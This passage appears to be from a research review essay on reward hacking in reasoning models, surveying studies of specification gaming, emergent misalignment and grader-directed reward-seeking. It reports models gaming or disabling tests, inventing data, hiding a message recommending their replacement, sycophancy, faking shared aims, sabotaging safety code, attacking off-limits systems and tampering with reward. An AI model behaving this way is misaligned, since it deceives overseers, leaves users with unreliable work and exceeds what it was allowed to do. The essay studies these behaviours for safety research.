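Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want. A customer-service agent can leave out the link for rating its work when the customer is angry. A sales agent that can't reach its quota honestly can record sales that don't count. A data-entry agent can invent a summary of an article whose file is empty, and an email assistant can hide a message recommending its replacement. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt reveals that a wrong or unethical answer will score highest. The last two use programming problems that each have one faulty test, so a program can pass every test only by violating the problem statement.

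The researchers compared four open models with the versions they were trained from. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often. The relative increase was 32% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 56% for DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, and up to 170% for the Qwen and Mistral pairs. Averaged over the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by 43% in the five settings without coding and by 301% in the three with coding.

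As with the Transferability Index, these are relative increases, so a low starting rate can make a small change look large. All four models were trained with RLVR on mathematics and code, but some also had reinforcement learning with reward models on a wider range of tasks, and the Olmo comparison includes preference training.

Alparslan and colleagues also tested the Olmo pair, using their written scenarios about shutdown, deception and hacking. The rate of instrumental behaviour fell by more than a third in those scenarios, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the rate of exploitation rose by about a third across seven of their eight settings. They left out the eighth, data entry, because Olmo's developers had not trained the models to use tools. Both changes are modest, and the first depends on an unreliable judge. If both results hold, training made the model more willing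 to satisfy a faulty check but no more willing to avoid shutdown or deceive its supervisors. That combination is easier to explain by a disposition tied to checks than by a broad set of instrumental goals.

Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to account for the increase. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of six commercial models from low to high, all six exploited more often overall. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model exploited less in at least one setting. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with reasoning switched off as at high effort.

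Models also exploited the reward less often when the prompt forbade the relevant exploit, except for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming settings. Partial compliance is what we should expect if the models have a disposition to exploit that conflicts with the prompt. A model aiming for a high score might have looked for an exploit that the prompt didn't mention, and these measurements could miss that.

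### Whether greater skill explains the rise

A model can exploit a check only if it is able to, so the measured rate combines two things:

exploit rate = share of tasks on which the model can exploit × share of those on which it does

Suppose a model can exploit 20% of the tasks before training and does so in half of those cases, so its exploit rate is 10%. If training raises the share it can exploit to 80% and it still exploits half of those, the rate becomes 40%. That is a 300% rise, about what the coding settings showed, though the model is no more inclined to exploit than before.

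Some of the coding result probably comes from skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning, the models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they could not exploit the reward there. On the programming problems, a program has to pass the correct tests as well as the faulty one. The 43% increase elsewhere is better evidence of a changed tendency, because choosing option B or leaving out a link takes very little skill.

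A researcher could separate skill at exploiting from the tendency to exploit by asking the models to do it. If the versions before and after training find equally many exploits when told to look, any gap that appears without that instruction reflects tendency. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares behavior with and without the instruction in Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, after fine-tuning on examples of exploits. When told to look, both models found about 35% of the exploits in a test set of 13 new types. When not told, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. Models with similar skill can therefore differ greatly in how often they use it. Researchers could repeat this test on the four pairs without training new models, since all eight are available.

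Even then, the cause of any change in the tendency to exploit rewards would remain uncertain. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much comes from exploits that earned rewards in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that training teaches. To find out, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on problems with reliable checks and another on problems with faulty checks, then compare them.

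### From an arithmetic game to ordinary programming

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that experiment. It puts Countdown, the number game from the transfer studies, into two files. One states the puzzle and has a gap for the answer, and the other checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle or alter the files until the check passes. Apart from a small bonus for format, the training reward depended only on the check. The researchers also calculated whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use this in training.

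They trained eight instruct models this way with GRPO. Two, both from the Qwen2.5 family, learned to exploit the files. The other six got better at the game, so a faulty check alone did not make most models exploit it.

The researchers then gave the resistant models supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, using worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every answer that passed the check, which is common practice. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 answers they kept (about 1.2%) had passed by exploiting it. After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever exploited the files. Once RLVR began, several started exploiting them within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up doing so in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and the smaller models that did learn to exploit stayed below 20%.

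GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how so few examples could matter. If a model exploits in 1.2% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one exploit about 18% of the time. On a puzzle that the model can't otherwise solve, a lone exploit gets an advantage of +3.87 and the 15 honest failures get −0.26 each. The exploit also works on every puzzle, while the honest methods fail on some. In the two-stage model of strategy selection, a strategy that earns the reward on every practice problem eventually displaces those that earn it on most. Khalifa and colleagues saw this displacement in some models that could already solve puzzles but stopped doing so.

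The habit then appeared in ordinary programming. The researchers tested three models on HumanEval, showing them a few of the tests and hiding the rest. They used a language model to identify which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had merely fitted those tests without attempting the general problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of such solutions rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after RLVR on the game, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after RLVR. The rates on a set of harder programming problems were lower but followed a similar pattern.

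The exploits also differed. In the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had disabled the check, whereas on HumanEval the models wrote programs to fit the visible answers. Khalifa and colleagues infer from this difference that a disposition to exploit carried over, rather than a particular technique. I think this is right, but both settings are programming tasks with visible tests, and the researchers leave open whether the habit spreads beyond code.

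The share of exploits covers only solutions that passed the visible tests. This controls for skill, since a model that fails every test would otherwise look perfectly honest. But it creates a smaller problem, because if training damages honest problem-solving, the share rises even when the number of exploits doesn't. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems honestly and exploits 3, a share of 4%. If it later solves 30 honestly and still exploits 3, the share is 9%. The share would reach 41% this way only if the model solved about 4 honestly, so lost skill is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Separate counts of honest passes, exploits and failures would show how much of the increase it explains.

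### Between code and flattery

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that the habit can spread beyond programming. They trained language models against a learned reward model and deliberately rewarded one policy for finding the reward model's weaknesses while evading a detector. They did this separately for sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padded answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks.

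| Exploit rewarded in training | Sycophancy afterwards | Code gaming afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code gaming only | 58.7% | – |
| Sycophancy only | – | 28.3% |
| All three kinds | 68.9% | 59.7% |

Training on code gaming alone produced about two-thirds of the increase in sycophancy that training on all three exploits did. Training on sycophancy alone produced a bit over two-fifths of the corresponding increase in code gaming. Both effects are large, though the tasks share neither subject nor format. Agreeing with a user takes no skill, so the effects are hard to explain as the transfer of a skill.

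But the comparison lacks a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on code without exploits. Standard reinforcement learning against the reward model for conversation roughly doubled sycophancy in these experiments, from 36.2% to 71.8% in Llama-2-7B. A model that became less sure of its factual answers, or more agreeable, after training on code would also appear to show the spread of reward hacking. The policy also had to evade a detector during training, whereas RLVR is not meant to teach a model to cheat.

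Beigi and colleagues trained the detector to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal representations, then tested it on other kinds of exploit. They measured the chance that it ranks an honest answer above an exploitative one, where 0.5 is guessing. This was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and padding, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and code gaming. The reward model therefore represented sycophancy and code gaming quite differently, even though the policies that learned one did more of the other.

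### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for why exploitation carries over is that the model learns a habit. Reinforcement makes certain moves more probable, such as reading the tests before the problem, and the model repeats them in situations that resemble training. Alex Turner thinks reward works this way in general. On this view, exploitation spreads in the same way as reasoning methods like casework or working backward.

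Reward exploitation might also carry over by changing how the model represents itself. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people and machines that cheat, and of what else they tend to do. If reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards cheating, the model might become more likely to produce text that fits such a character, including lies and sabotage that were never rewarded. Researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

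The remaining explanation is that high reward has become a lasting goal for the model. It would then exploit checks in order to score highly, using whatever means the situation offered.

All three predict exploitation when a faulty check resembles those in training. They differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Learned habit | Changed self-image | Reward as a standing objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar kind of check | The model exploits it if a known trick happens to fit | It tends to cheat, and may be open about having bad aims | It investigates how the check works and searches until it finds a way through |
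| No reward or checker present | It behaves normally | It misbehaves anyway, for example by deceiving users or helping wrongdoers | It behaves normally, or looks for a way to obtain reward later |
| It learns that the checker wants something new | Little changes | Little changes | Its behaviour shifts to match |

Removing the checker therefore tests the self-image explanation well, but it is a poor way to tell a habit from an objective limited to the current task's reward, because a model with that objective gains nothing by misbehaving when there is no reward. To tell those two apart, researchers have to change the check or the model's beliefs about it.

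### Misconduct that no reward encouraged

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reported the most striking spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the team first fine-tuned a model on invented documents describing ways to exploit its checks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's production. The model went on to misbehave in settings unrelated to those exploits. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. This would be expected if training had changed the model's self-image, but not if it had only taught a habit of exploiting tests.

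Preventing the reward hacking, giving the model varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting each limited the spread. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model to exploit the loophole, and the developers later remove that instruction. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to disobey. If inoculation works, the meaning of the act in context matters as well as the act, which is the best evidence for the self-image explanation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a later result that complicates this, in which fine-tuning a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misalignment once the model learned to hack.

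Other groups have had trouble reproducing the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models consistently learned to hack, but other misconduct appeared only in some models and runs, mostly as interference with monitoring or false accusations against a colleague. The highest rates were only around 4% to 12%, and rates varied between training runs.

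Yudelson and Ivanov used no invented documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of exploitable coding environments and let the models discover the exploits. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before doing so. Yet the researchers found almost no other misconduct. The models scored about zero on the six behavioural tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except one that the original Kimi also failed. Questions about the models' goals and automated audits of their conversations revealed no misconduct either.

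The researchers also tried to get the models to misbehave more generally. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that exploiting the checks was one of the clearest signs of a misaligned model and that the model must never do it. The rate of hacking dropped for a while and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts the researchers examined. The models disobeyed the instruction thousands of times but did not start to misbehave more generally.

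One suggested reason is the variety of the exploits. A model that uses the same trick every time might develop an identity as a cheat, whereas one that needs many tricks might learn a set of techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation partly after the fact, and that the real environments at Anthropic were probably at least as varied as theirs. The invented documents may matter more, because they describe many exploits as instances of one thing. This could prepare the model to treat reward hacking as a trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Consistent with this, both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned after SFT on the kind of data that had caused misalignment in earlier work, so the models are capable of it.

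Reward hacking learned through supervised fine-tuning also carries over to very different tasks. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless reward hacks tried to cheat in 94% of chess games. We should be careful about using fine-tuning results to predict what RLVR will do, because worked examples show a model what sort of character gives such answers, whereas RLVR only reinforces what the model already does.

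### Models with a trained character

If the spread came from a change in the model's self-image, a model with a firmly established character might resist it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by teaching GPT-OSS 20B a constitution of five rules, including "never game an evaluation" and "be honest". They fine-tuned the model on documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally used reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The constitution also included arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, to see how much of the character survived later training. They then rewarded the model for hacking in coding environments.

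In models without character training, the rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Models with character training also learned to hack. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution, with a judge rewarding answers that followed it, did not reduce the hacking.

On single-turn text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note when the prompt reveals a crude scoring rule, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the ordinary model. Their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but their preference for American companies often faded. Serious misalignment stayed near zero in all the models, and they got only slightly worse on a test of harmful actions by agents. So the training produced a strong habit in the kind of task it rewarded but left much of the character intact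 elsewhere. A complete change of self-image should have affected the other tasks too.

A parallel experiment suggests how a model can keep a rule while habitually breaking it. The researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Both kinds of model learned to comply, but the character-trained models kept their rules and narrowed the scope, arguing before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Such arguments should make misconduct easier to catch by reading the chain of thought, but after the coding experiment, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than the ordinary model's on one set of tasks. All these results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, and the researchers deliberately made every coding environment exploitable.

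### When no grader is in sight

The strongest evidence that models can come to pursue reward as an objective comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They think something similar could plausibly happen to a developer that made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, the model attacked systems that its instructions had placed off limits to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model's chains of thought expressed a strong desire to please the grader, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to the causes of behaviour.

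When an evaluation had no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward, the same model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This counts against the idea that the model's self-image had changed, since such a change should show up with or without a grader. But the model had also learned more than a set of tricks, because it carried out long sequences of harmful actions in unfamiliar simulations.

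Something similar may have happened outside simulations in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

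The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained were much less persistent than Anthropic's. In one new environment, they rarely looked for the file that calculated their score, though they exploited it when they did. In other environments, they tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed. Instead, they saw large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks and small gains on less similar ones. They conclude that the models had a set of techniques and a slight drive to use them. They add that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more consistent reward-seeking, so the difference from Anthropic's model could be a matter of degree.

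### Changing what the model believes about the grader

The remaining prediction concerns what happens when the checker's wishes change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested it at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain programming style and the developer's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write ordinary code, and the researchers calculate

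grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't − rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both the grader and the developer has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. The grader's and developer's preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only that graders like a style might adopt it assuming that users like it too.

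The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training. When the documents set users, developers and an invented European law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed close to zero. The growth was therefore specific to graders and didn't come from a general increase in deference to authority or in sensitivity to the documents. In the same run, a late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one incidental example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 when a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

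A habit tied to particular tricks would not change in this way, so these results favour some kind of aim directed at the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward-hacking models based on GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, apparently the ones that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. On one coding style, the average gap for GPT-OSS rose from 33 to 86 points after it learned to hack, while Kimi's changed far less. A gap of 86 points would be puzzling if GPT-OSS had learned only a set of tricks.

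The two results are compatible if the model tries to satisfy a grader once it has been told what the grader rewards, but makes little effort to find this out for itself. The invented documents supplied that information, and the coding tasks were close to what the model had practised on. In the environments where Yudelson and Ivanov saw little hacking, the model would have had to work out how the score was calculated. If this explanation is right, the model learned to aim for reward in graded programming work, but is less able to discover how new graders work.

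By the earlier definitions, this is closest to a contextual preference, since the model pursues reward across different subjects but only where a grader is evident. The distinction is only partly reassuring, because commercial agents usually work under some check, such as a test suite, a customer rating or a sales quota. It is also difficult to confirm. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and an aligned one can look identical while a grader is watching, and a grader might be watching in any evaluation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but the researchers treat that count as a lower bound. A model that appears aligned when no grader is mentioned may have no aim beyond the task, or it may have guessed that someone is grading its alignment.
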